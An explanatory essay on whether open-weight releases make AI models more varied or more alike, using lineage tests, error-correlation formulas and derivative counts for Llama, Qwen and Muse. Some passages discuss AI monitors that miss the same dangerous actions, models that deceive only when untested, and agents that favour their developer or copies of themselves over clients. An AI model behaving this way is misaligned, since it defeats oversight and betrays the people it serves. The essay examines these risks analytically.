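# Whether open-weight releases diversify or homogenize the population of AI models

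## Open weights, lineages and why independence matters

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, alter it, and publish the altered version for others to alter again. One release can therefore lead to thousands of models, built for purposes the original developer did not foresee.

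People disagree about whether open-weight releases make the population of AI models more varied in the way that matters for safety, so that a hidden flaw in one model would be absent from the others. A thousand models that all misread the same question or fail under the same attack are, for safety purposes, much closer to one model than to a thousand.

### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, and presumably most of its mistakes about the world do too. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer post-trains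 it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. Post-training strongly shapes the model's tone, its refusals and its tendency to reason at length before answering.

Pretraining is a much larger job than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained one family of models. Pretraining the model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, including two short stages on more selective data and longer documents. Post-training took about nine days, including trials to find good settings. The gap is even wider in the amount of text used. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in the smaller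 Olmo 3 model's main pretraining stage and 45 billion in post-training for the family, less than one per cent as many. The proportion is not fixed, since the Olmo team later ran reinforcement learning on the larger model for another 21 days, but it explains why so many people prefer to start from somebody else's weights.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that provides the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the network's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Such a release usually leaves out the training data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which come with code for running them but not for training them, and have a restrictive licence. A few developers, including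 the Olmo team, also publish the training data and code, and their models count as fully open.

Releasing only the weights limits what a recipient can do about a flaw. Nobody outside the original developer can rerun pretraining with a suspect source removed, or look up which documents taught the model something false. The developer, in turn, cannot recall the flawed weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release.

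### Derivatives and lineages

A derivative is a model made by changing the weights of an existing model, called its base. Developers can fine-tune the base (train it further on a smaller set of examples), add a small set of weights called an adapter, merge its weights arithmetically with those of other models, or compress it. All the models that descend from one pretraining run form a lineage. Starting a new lineage requires pretraining a network from random weights.

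Researchers can test whether two models share an ancestor. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, does not change how the model behaves. Each pretraining run therefore produces its own arbitrary order, which fine-tuning preserves. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match every unit in one model to the most similar unit in another. The units line up in sequence if the models share an ancestor; otherwise, the matching looks random. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They still detected the ancestry of one model, Llemma, after a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself had received.

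Ancestry concerns a model's weights, but safety depends on its behaviour. Most derivation changes behaviour only to a limited extent, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this observation to build a different test, which compares outputs. But models can also behave alike without shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from different random numbers, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, likewise separate descendants from distilled models. This distinction suits a company tracing copies of its product, but it is much less useful for judging safety, since two models with unrelated weights may have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

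### Why failures should not coincide

Many plans for overseeing AI systems use one model to check another, either as a judge that grades answers or as a monitor that flags an agent's dangerous actions. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of these actions. If they miss exactly the same actions, the figure stays at 10 per cent and the second monitor adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, it is 5.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with judges. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrates weaker models whose errors resemble its own.

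Independence also matters when models aren't checking one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that if most AI agents run on a few similar models, they are liable to share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. A misaligned tendency in one widely used base model could then appear in many places at once, leaving few unaffected systems to detect it or take over the work.

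Variety among models makes it less likely that all of them share a dangerous tendency, but more likely that at least one has it. If ten models each have a 5 per cent chance of having the tendency and are effectively copies, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten have it. If they are independent, the chance that all ten have it is negligible, but the chance that at least one does rises to about 40 per cent. Independence therefore helps when the sound models can contain a bad one, but makes matters worse if a single bad one is enough to cause disaster.

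Models can share factual errors, security weaknesses or dispositions, and evidence that they share one is weak evidence that they share the others. Factual errors are the easiest to study because a researcher can give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers. The average rate of shared errors is informative because no attacker is choosing the questions.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately to exploit security weaknesses. An attacker who has downloaded a base model can spend as long as they like searching for an input that makes it ignore its rules, then try that input on every product built from it. Two models may respond differently to almost all ordinary inputs and still both fail on the attacker's, so a low average correlation between them does little to rule out a shared weakness.

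Dispositions are tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. They may appear only in circumstances that no test reproduces, and a model disposed to deceive may behave well when tested. They can also change separately from a model's other properties. A company might thoroughly retrain a model's manners but leave its false beliefs and its vulnerability to attack mostly unchanged.

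### Monoculture and shared components

The worry about homogeneity is older than language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one pathogen can destroy a crop that is all of one variety. More surprisingly, they show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an outside shock.

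Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking, and when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of either is on average better than the second choice of the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions on how rankings go wrong, each firm does best to adopt the algorithm whatever its rival does, but both would have hired better people if both had kept their own evaluators.

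The loss can be small. In one of their examples, with three candidates, it is about 4 per cent, and under one standard model of ranking it disappears. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in such hiring markets and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Hiring is quite different from AI safety, but the same incentive applies. A developer who picks the best available base is acting sensibly, and so is every other developer who picks the same one, but none of them bears the group's loss of variety.

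Developers seldom deploy exactly the same system, but they do share components. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extend the idea of monoculture to such cases. They propose the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems with common components, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to fail the same people. They test this by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10 per cent of people and both fail the same 3 per cent, the score is 3, because independent failures would overlap for only 1 per cent.

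The hypothesis held up reasonably well for shared data. Bommasani and colleagues trained small classifiers on records such as credit files and US census responses. In one condition every model got the same sample, and in the other each got a separate sample from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, but models that shared a sample generally misclassified the same people more often.

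The results for a shared base model were mixed. On photographs of faces, classifiers built on CLIP, a large image model, had failures that overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch on those photographs, the opposite of what was predicted. The researchers conjecture that CLIP's much broader training kept its derivatives from absorbing the quirks of one small dataset. For both images and text, training only a final layer on top of a frozen base gave more overlapping failures than fine-tuning the whole network. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the base's weights untouched gave about as little overlap as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how much failures overlap. These classifiers are tiny by present standards, so the results are only a reason to test derivatives before assuming that they fail together.

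Shared data may be the harder problem to fix. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in simple classifiers. Some errors come from randomness in a particular training run, and a second run on the same data has a fair chance of avoiding them. Others occur in every run because the data lack the information needed to learn the right answer, for instance when a rare group of people is missing from the sample. If language models are similar, a new pretraining run on the same text would avoid only some of the errors it might otherwise share with the old one. A derivative model would lack even this partial benefit, because it keeps the pretraining run of the model it came from.

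### Counting models that are partly alike

There is a simple way to put a number on partial independence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When N models have equal error rates and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, the effective number is

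N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N. If the errors have correlation r, they cancel less, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent models that would give the same variance, which is N / (1 + (N − 1)r). Ten models count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, when r = 0.5, and as 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, when r = 0.2. Adding models soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. Studies of AI judges have found similar values. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine were equivalent to about 2.2.

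Some pairs of open-weight models are more correlated than others, and one would expect models within a lineage to be more alike than models from different lineages. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten lineages of 100 models each, and that errors correlate at 0.8 within a lineage and at 0.2 between lineages. The average correlation over all pairs is then about 0.26. The formula still works with this average in place of r, and gives an effective number of 3.8 for the thousand models. Ten models, one from each lineage, give 3.6. Adding the other 990 therefore raises the effective number about as much as adding three new lineages with one model each.

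The number describes only the precision of an average. Hossain and colleagues warn that it neither predicts how accurate a majority vote will be nor means that three or four judges could replace their ten. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. An average over ordinary questions may also barely reflect the danger from an attacker with one good exploit, or from a disposition that appears once in a million conversations.

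### Compared with what?

Even r depends on a choice of baseline. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look correlated even if nothing connects them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent correlation between language models disappears once the analysis allows for the difficulty of each question. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, which can hide a real resemblance. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among those models seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

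Some argue that open-weight releases diversify models, because many people with different aims adapt and repair a model until its descendants fail in different ways. Others argue that releases homogenize models, because all those people start from a handful of pretraining runs and spread the flaws of those runs further than one company could. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has points that support each side: openness lets a larger and more diverse group of practitioners find and fix flaws, but a flawed model can't practically be recalled once it is released.

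Whether an open-weight release makes models more or less diverse depends on what would have happened without it. The people who built on the model might have trained their own, used another, or done without. If ten firms would otherwise have subscribed to the same closed service, they would have shared every flaw in its model. Ten separately fine-tuned derivatives of an open model are likely to be at least somewhat more varied, although the closed provider could have corrected a flaw for all ten firms at once. The derivatives probably add less independence than another pretraining run by a different developer on different data, but somebody would have had to pay for that run.

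## Llama and the argument that open release creates variety

Meta's Llama models became a common base for people building their own chat assistants. Developers had built on earlier open-weight language models, such as Google's BERT, for years, but mostly to classify or search text. The Llama family began in February 2023, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*. Meta announced four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public message board, making them available to anyone.

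Two well-known derivatives followed in March. A group at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest Llama on 52,000 instructions and answers, which they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The project cost less than $600. A group led by researchers at Berkeley made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight Llama on about 70,000 conversations that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had shared online. Training it cost about $300.

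Alpaca and Vicuna showed how cheaply outsiders could turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but they were not very independent of each other. Meta had trained their Llama base models on the same collection of text, although it pretrained them separately, so strictly speaking they belong to different lineages. In post-training, both teams were in effect distilling OpenAI's models.

Llama 2 came out in July 2023 with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Meta's leaders had argued every week about whether to open the model, and credits the release with starting an industry of startups. Llama 3 followed in 2024. Meta pretrained each main generation from scratch, so Llama is several lineages from one developer.

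### The case for variety

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in a March 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argues that an unbiased AI system is impossible because people disagree about what counts as bias. Democracies faced the same problem with newspapers and settled on a free and diverse press. LeCun expects that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, so he thinks assistants need to be diverse too. Only a few companies can afford to train a base model, but if some of the best ones are open, any government, company or group of citizens can fine-tune one on its own data. His examples were a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 official languages of India and a startup building models for the local languages of Senegal, where doctors are scarce and people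 need medical information.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put more weight on control in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that organisations do not want to depend on a supplier who can change a model, alter its terms of use or stop serving it. The same month, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. NTIA (2024) said that open weights let developers build on earlier work, which puts AI tools within reach of small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

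None of these texts claims that derivatives will fail independently. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It accepts that building many applications on one model creates a monoculture, but suggests that open models may lessen this because people can customise them more deeply and so get more diverse behaviour.

The argument has four steps. Open release brings in more builders. Those builders post-train the model in different ways. No single owner can then change or withdraw all the resulting models. Some of the builders learn enough from the release to train new models of their own.

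### More builders, and what they change

Open release brings in more developers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share has since fallen sharply, while the share of developers outside the top twenty has risen from about 20 per cent to more than half.

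A download of a derivative, however, can be credited either to its maker or to the developer of its base model. Crediting the maker measures variety of ownership, while crediting the base developer comes closer to measuring variety of weights. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which mostly republishes other developers' models in compressed form, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that pretrains its own models, had 9.6 per cent.

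Longpre and colleagues still find a rise in small developers when they credit each derived model to the developer of its base model, so the base models have probably become more varied too. But the figures also cover image and speech models, so they are weak evidence about language models. Hugging Face's records often omit which model another was built from, and the researchers had people fill in this information only for the most downloaded models.

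Whether different builders produce models that fail differently depends on what they change. A version of Llama 2 that speaks Tamil benefits Tamil speakers, and a builder who retrains a model's refusals or political slant has changed some of its dispositions. But if the base model has learned something false about a drug, a version fine-tuned to speak Wolof may just repeat the mistake in Wolof. LeCun's comparison with the press has the same weakness, since newspapers with different owners and politics can all print the same error if they take the story from one news agency.

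Cost also limits how much builders change. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates the hardware needed to fine-tune a recent Meta model with 30 billion weights. Training an adapter needs one high-end processor, retraining all the weights needs eight, and full reinforcement learning usually needs more. Most hobbyists and small firms will therefore choose the adapter. But changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily make the resulting models more alike. The text classifiers of Bommasani and colleagues overlapped about as little when nearly all the base model's weights stayed fixed as when they all changed.

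### Who can change the models

The argument about control is much stronger. The owner of a closed model can alter it for every user on the same day, by mistake, for profit or under pressure from a government. Maddyness reports that LeCun's warnings about this gained force in 2026, when a decision suspended foreign users' access to some of Anthropic's tools. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can alter or suspend the model for all of them at once. Separate ownership therefore removes one cause of simultaneous failure, a bad decision by a single owner.

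Open release does not fix flaws already in the released weights. Five hundred companies that each hold a copy of Llama 3 can make different decisions about it, but they all have the same model until they retrain it, and each company has to find and fix the model's flaws separately.

### Whether a release leads to new pretraining runs

Open release would add most to the variety of weights if it led to pretraining by people who would not otherwise have done it. The French company Mistral is not a clear example of this, though in September 2023 it released a model that it had pretrained itself. Two of its three founders had learned how to pretrain a model by working on the first Llama at Meta, so they did not need the published weights for that.

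An outsider can learn rather little about pretraining from weights alone, and developers now disclose less beyond the weights. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

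A good free base model also removes much of the reason to pretrain another. The Indian project that LeCun described fine-tuned Llama 2. Pretraining a new model would have cost far more, and the result might well have been worse. Nobody can count the pretraining runs that Llama's availability prevented, so it is hard to tell whether Llama led to more pretraining runs overall or fewer.

LeCun's more recent proposal aims for a variety of assistants built on one shared model. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech at the United Nations in which LeCun, who has since left Meta, promotes Project Tapestry. Countries, universities and companies would each train on their own cultural material. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, they would send only the resulting weights, not the material, to a central server, which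 would average the weights into one shared model. Anyone could then fine-tune that model into an assistant for their own population.

Tapestry would draw on more varied text than any one company has, so the shared model might make fewer mistakes about Kazakhstan or Senegal. Every assistant built on it would inherit any remaining mistakes. LeCun says that several countries can already train language models that are good but not great, and he expects people to use whichever system is best. If Tapestry succeeded, it could therefore replace several independent national models with one, even as the number of assistants grew.

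### Agents that check one another

In August 2026 Zuckerberg extended the argument from culture to the control of AI. "Humanity is not a monoculture", he writes in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and no single superintelligence could serve everyone's conflicting values. He proposes giving as many people and businesses as possible their own agents, each aligned to its owner's goals, so that the agents check and compete with one another. In one of his thought experiments, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when in the wrong. He argues that courts would be fairer if everybody had such a lawyer.

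This works for conflicts of interest. Two lawyers with opposed clients have a strong incentive to expose each other's bad arguments, even if both run on the same model. But if that model misreads a statute, neither lawyer will notice the other's mistake. A model that favoured its developer, or other copies of itself, over its clients would be worse, because the two lawyers would no longer really be opponents.

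Zuckerberg adds that the balance would be even better with several leading laboratories whose models have different values. This is a separate condition that bears on variety of weights, and a single company could supply agents to billions of people without meeting it. He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise their agents, alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved. Daily use would surely expose common faults, but it is a poor test for a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances. If the agents share a base model, those circumstances could trigger the disposition in many of them at once.

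### Meta's turn away from open weights and back

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reported that three months later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, given the risks of superintelligence. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which by then was getting a middling reception, and noted Zuckerberg's promise that open models would follow.

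The first of them, Muse Glimmer, appeared on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and a standard open-source licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, considers an improvement on Llama's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a much larger model, released in October, with 816 billion weights. Its licence limits commercial use. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons.

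Muse gave builders bases that do not descend from Llama, but its two open models are probably not independent of each other. Nolan reports that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, so Glimmer may have picked up some of the larger model's errors along with its skills.

Hugging Face also reports how often attacks on AI agents succeeded in a test of Glimmer and two rival open models. The success rate was 28.4 per cent against Glimmer, 25.6 per cent against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3 per cent against Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models differ in how often they fail, but every attack that worked on Gemma could also have worked on the other two. Only results for each attack would show whether it did.

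### When a family declines

A derivative keeps working after its base goes out of fashion, but its makers lose the prospect of a better base from the same source. Even in a thriving family, improvements never reach a derivative automatically. Vicuna's developers had to fine-tune again when they moved from Llama to Llama 2. If no new Llama is coming, people who maintain derivatives can keep an ageing model, with any weaknesses that attackers have found in it by then, or start again from another family. They can reuse their training examples, but an adapter made for Llama will not fit a different base.

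Old derivatives also remain in the statistics after people have stopped using them. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software accounts for many downloads of older models. For instance, one popular program for running language models downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. The researchers therefore often count a download only if the model is less than a year old. Counting every Llama derivative ever published would make the population look larger, and perhaps more varied, than the set of models people actually use.

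The decline of a dominant model family makes the population more diverse if builders scatter among several new bases. If most of them pick the same replacement, they are as concentrated as before. LeCun told The Next Web that Meta's retreat from Llama had left the West without a credible open platform, and that a political decision could restrict the Chinese alternatives overnight. Such a decision could cut off future versions, but not copies that people already have. Many users had moved by August 2026, when Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

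## Qwen and the number of separate bases behind open models

As Llama declined, Alibaba's Qwen family became the most common base for new derivatives. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models and recorded how often people built on each. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

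Qwen also leads in downloads, with 153.6 million in February 2026, more than twice as many as the next eight developers combined. The lead comes mainly from small models. Six Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, had about as many downloads that month as all the models from six rivals, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, so a builder can start with a small one and move to a large one without leaving the family. theCUBE Research thinks offering this range is more likely to make a family the standard choice than releasing only very large models.

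Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, and found that people had added 180 to 210 a day since January. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition.

Qwen's lead looks smaller in these totals than in the monthly shares. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in the summer, more than half of Qwen's number, although Lambert and Brand credit Google's Gemma with only about a tenth of new ones. The totals include derivatives from earlier years, and probably also derivatives of Google's many models for classifying text or images, which Lambert and Brand leave out.

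### How derivatives are counted

All these counts rely on a field on a model's Hugging Face page where the uploader can name the base it was derived from. Researchers use this field to link derivatives to their bases, then have to decide which of the linked models to include.

Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its base is on their list and it has had more than five downloads. They also leave out copies in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on personal computers. Otherwise, a popular small model would seem to have far more descendants, many of them the same model in another format. Some spam still got through and distorted the figures for June 2024.

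Looser definitions give much larger totals. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. In August, a day after Hugging Face published its figure of 151,448, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000. If the looser count had grown at the same rate as the narrower one since the spring, it would have reached about 270,000 by then, so different definitions could explain most of the gap between the two companies' figures. Alibaba may also be counting models on its own platform, ModelScope.

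The strict count is the better guide to variety, since a compressed copy of a Qwen model is supposed to behave like the original and will have nearly all the same flaws. The looser count is more useful for estimating how far a flaw has spread, because people run those copies too.

Copies can also hide a model's ancestry. In the summer report, Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google. It republishes other developers' models, many of them Qwen models, in compressed or ready-to-fine-tune form. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names Unsloth as the base, a count based only on the immediate parent will not link the new model to Alibaba.

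### The effective number of bases

Shares can be turned into an effective number of bases. Pick two new derivatives from February 2026 at random. The chance that both come from Qwen is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 48 per cent, and the chance that both come from Llama is 0.11 × 0.11, or about 1 per cent. Adding up the squared shares of all the families gives the chance that the two derivatives belong to the same family. With n families of equal size that chance would be 1/n. The effective number is therefore the inverse of the sum:

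1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is one family's share.

How the other 20 per cent of new derivatives were split among families hardly affects the result. If they all came from one family, the sum would be 0.528 and the effective number 1.9; if they came from hundreds of tiny families, the figures would be 0.488 and 2.0. Either way, the new derivatives were about as concentrated as if builders had divided them equally between two families.

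This calculation is a special case of Clemen and Winkler's formula for dependent sources. If derivatives of the same family always make the same errors and derivatives of different families make unrelated ones, the average correlation between two derivatives is the sum of the families' squared shares. For a large population, the effective number is one divided by that average.

Suppose, more realistically, that errors correlate at 0.8 within a family and at 0.2 between families. With the February 2026 shares, the average correlation is 0.49 and the effective number is again about 2, because the lower correlation within families happens to offset the higher correlation between them. Ten families of equal size would give 3.8 under the same assumptions, so concentration on Qwen would reduce the effective number by nearly half.

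A bigger uncertainty is whether to treat Qwen as one base. Alibaba has released more than 460 models, in several generations and many sizes, from more than one pretraining run. If Qwen's 69 per cent came equally from ten runs with unrelated flaws, the effective number would be between 10 and 17. That is surely too high, since one company's models presumably share much of their training data and many engineering habits. But two is probably too low, because a flaw that arose by chance in one run need not appear in the next.

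Counting developers can also make the population look more varied than it is. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer edition. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models, many of them adapted to run well on their own chips. The main original American models above 100 billion weights were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

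### Turnover among the leading families

Qwen's lead is recent, and other families have led before. Mistral's first models were the base of 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama 3 then gave Meta the lead in the second half of 2024. Qwen's rise began in earnest with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and by mid-2025 it had more total derivatives than any other model, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

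Shares of usage have shifted even faster. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. Qwen did not lead in either June 2025 or January 2026. Between those months, DeepSeek's share of the tokens fell from 75.6 per cent to 31.1 per cent. By January the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent, with a model it had released in December.

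The table shows the results of the inverse-squares calculation for the shares that Lambert and Brand report. Each range covers the possible ways to divide the remaining share among unlisted families, from most concentrated to most scattered, assuming that no unlisted family was larger than the listed ones.

| Measure | Month | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | December 2023 | Mistral 57% | 2.0–3.1 |
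| New derivatives | August 2024 | Meta 44% | 2.5–5.2 |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | 2.0 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June 2025 | DeepSeek 75.6% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | 3.8–5.9 |

New derivatives were more concentrated in early 2026 than in mid-2024, while usage on OpenRouter had recently become much less concentrated and seems to have stayed fairly spread out. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in mid-2026 all came from Chinese companies. The article named Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu as makers, but not Alibaba.

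Model size probably explains the difference between builders and users. Few people can afford to fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but anyone can pay a hosting service to run one. Qwen has 44 per cent of the downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek has 47 per cent of those with more than 250 billion. By May 2026, the most downloaded single models in the middle sizes were OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, at 10 to 50 billion and 100 to 250 billion weights, and a Llama model, at 50 to 100 billion.

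Turnover offers some protection against known flaws. If researchers found a serious fault in Qwen, builders could switch to another model, as they have done before. But Qwen took about two years to go from 1 per cent to 69 per cent, and anyone with a product already in service could be slow to switch. Turnover doesn't help against unnoticed flaws, because they give nobody a reason to switch. It may even spread them, since builders keep using old model families. Llama and Gemma each kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives through a year in which Meta and Google released few models.

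Nothing yet suggests that Qwen is about to lose its place among builders. At the start of 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking it that year looked impossible. Several Western developers, including Mistral, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, released well-received models in the autumn. But by the end of November, Meta's Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million, far fewer than Qwen's 153.6 million in one month.

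### Which measure matters for safety

The right measure depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model gives many people the same wrong answer, the amount they use it matters most, and token counts come closest to measuring that. However, OpenRouter is only one service, and its figures exclude use by companies that run models on their own machines. Token counts also don't measure stakes, since a poem and a medical prescription may use the same number of tokens.

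Someone with an attack that works on one base will care more about how many separate products use that base. Downloads are a poor guide to this, because automated tests inflate them and a firm that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one. The number of derivatives is a somewhat better guide to how many builders depend on a base, but most derivatives have hardly any users. 华尔街见闻 reports that by the summer of 2026, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

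In Hugging Face's spring figures, 200 models accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The thousands of obscure derivatives therefore add little variety to what people run, however different they may be. The concentration also means that researchers could test most of the models in wide use, at least among those that people download.

If a developer picked an agent and a model to monitor it at random from the new derivatives of February 2026, the sum of squares gives the chance that both would come from the same family, which is about half. A careful developer would not pick at random, and could choose a monitor from a different family as long as a second family had a model good enough for the job. For that developer, a competent model from a family with 2 per cent of the derivatives is as useful as one from a family with 40 per cent.

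Each base's share of new derivatives is probably most informative about the near future, because it shows which base's flaws the next specialised models could inherit. These figures exclude closed models, so the whole population of AI models has more separate bases than they suggest, though an organisation that needs to run its own model cannot use the closed ones.

### What passes from parent to child

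Concentrated ancestry would matter less if derivatives changed a great deal from one generation to the next. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for such changes in the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Of the eighteen derived directly from the base, thirteen were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants. Some other trees ran to nearly forty generations.

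Laufer and colleagues compared models by the information on their pages, such as licence, languages and intended task. They converted each page's tags into a list of word frequencies, giving rare words extra weight, and measured how closely the lists matched. Models from the same family tree were much more alike than random pairs. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

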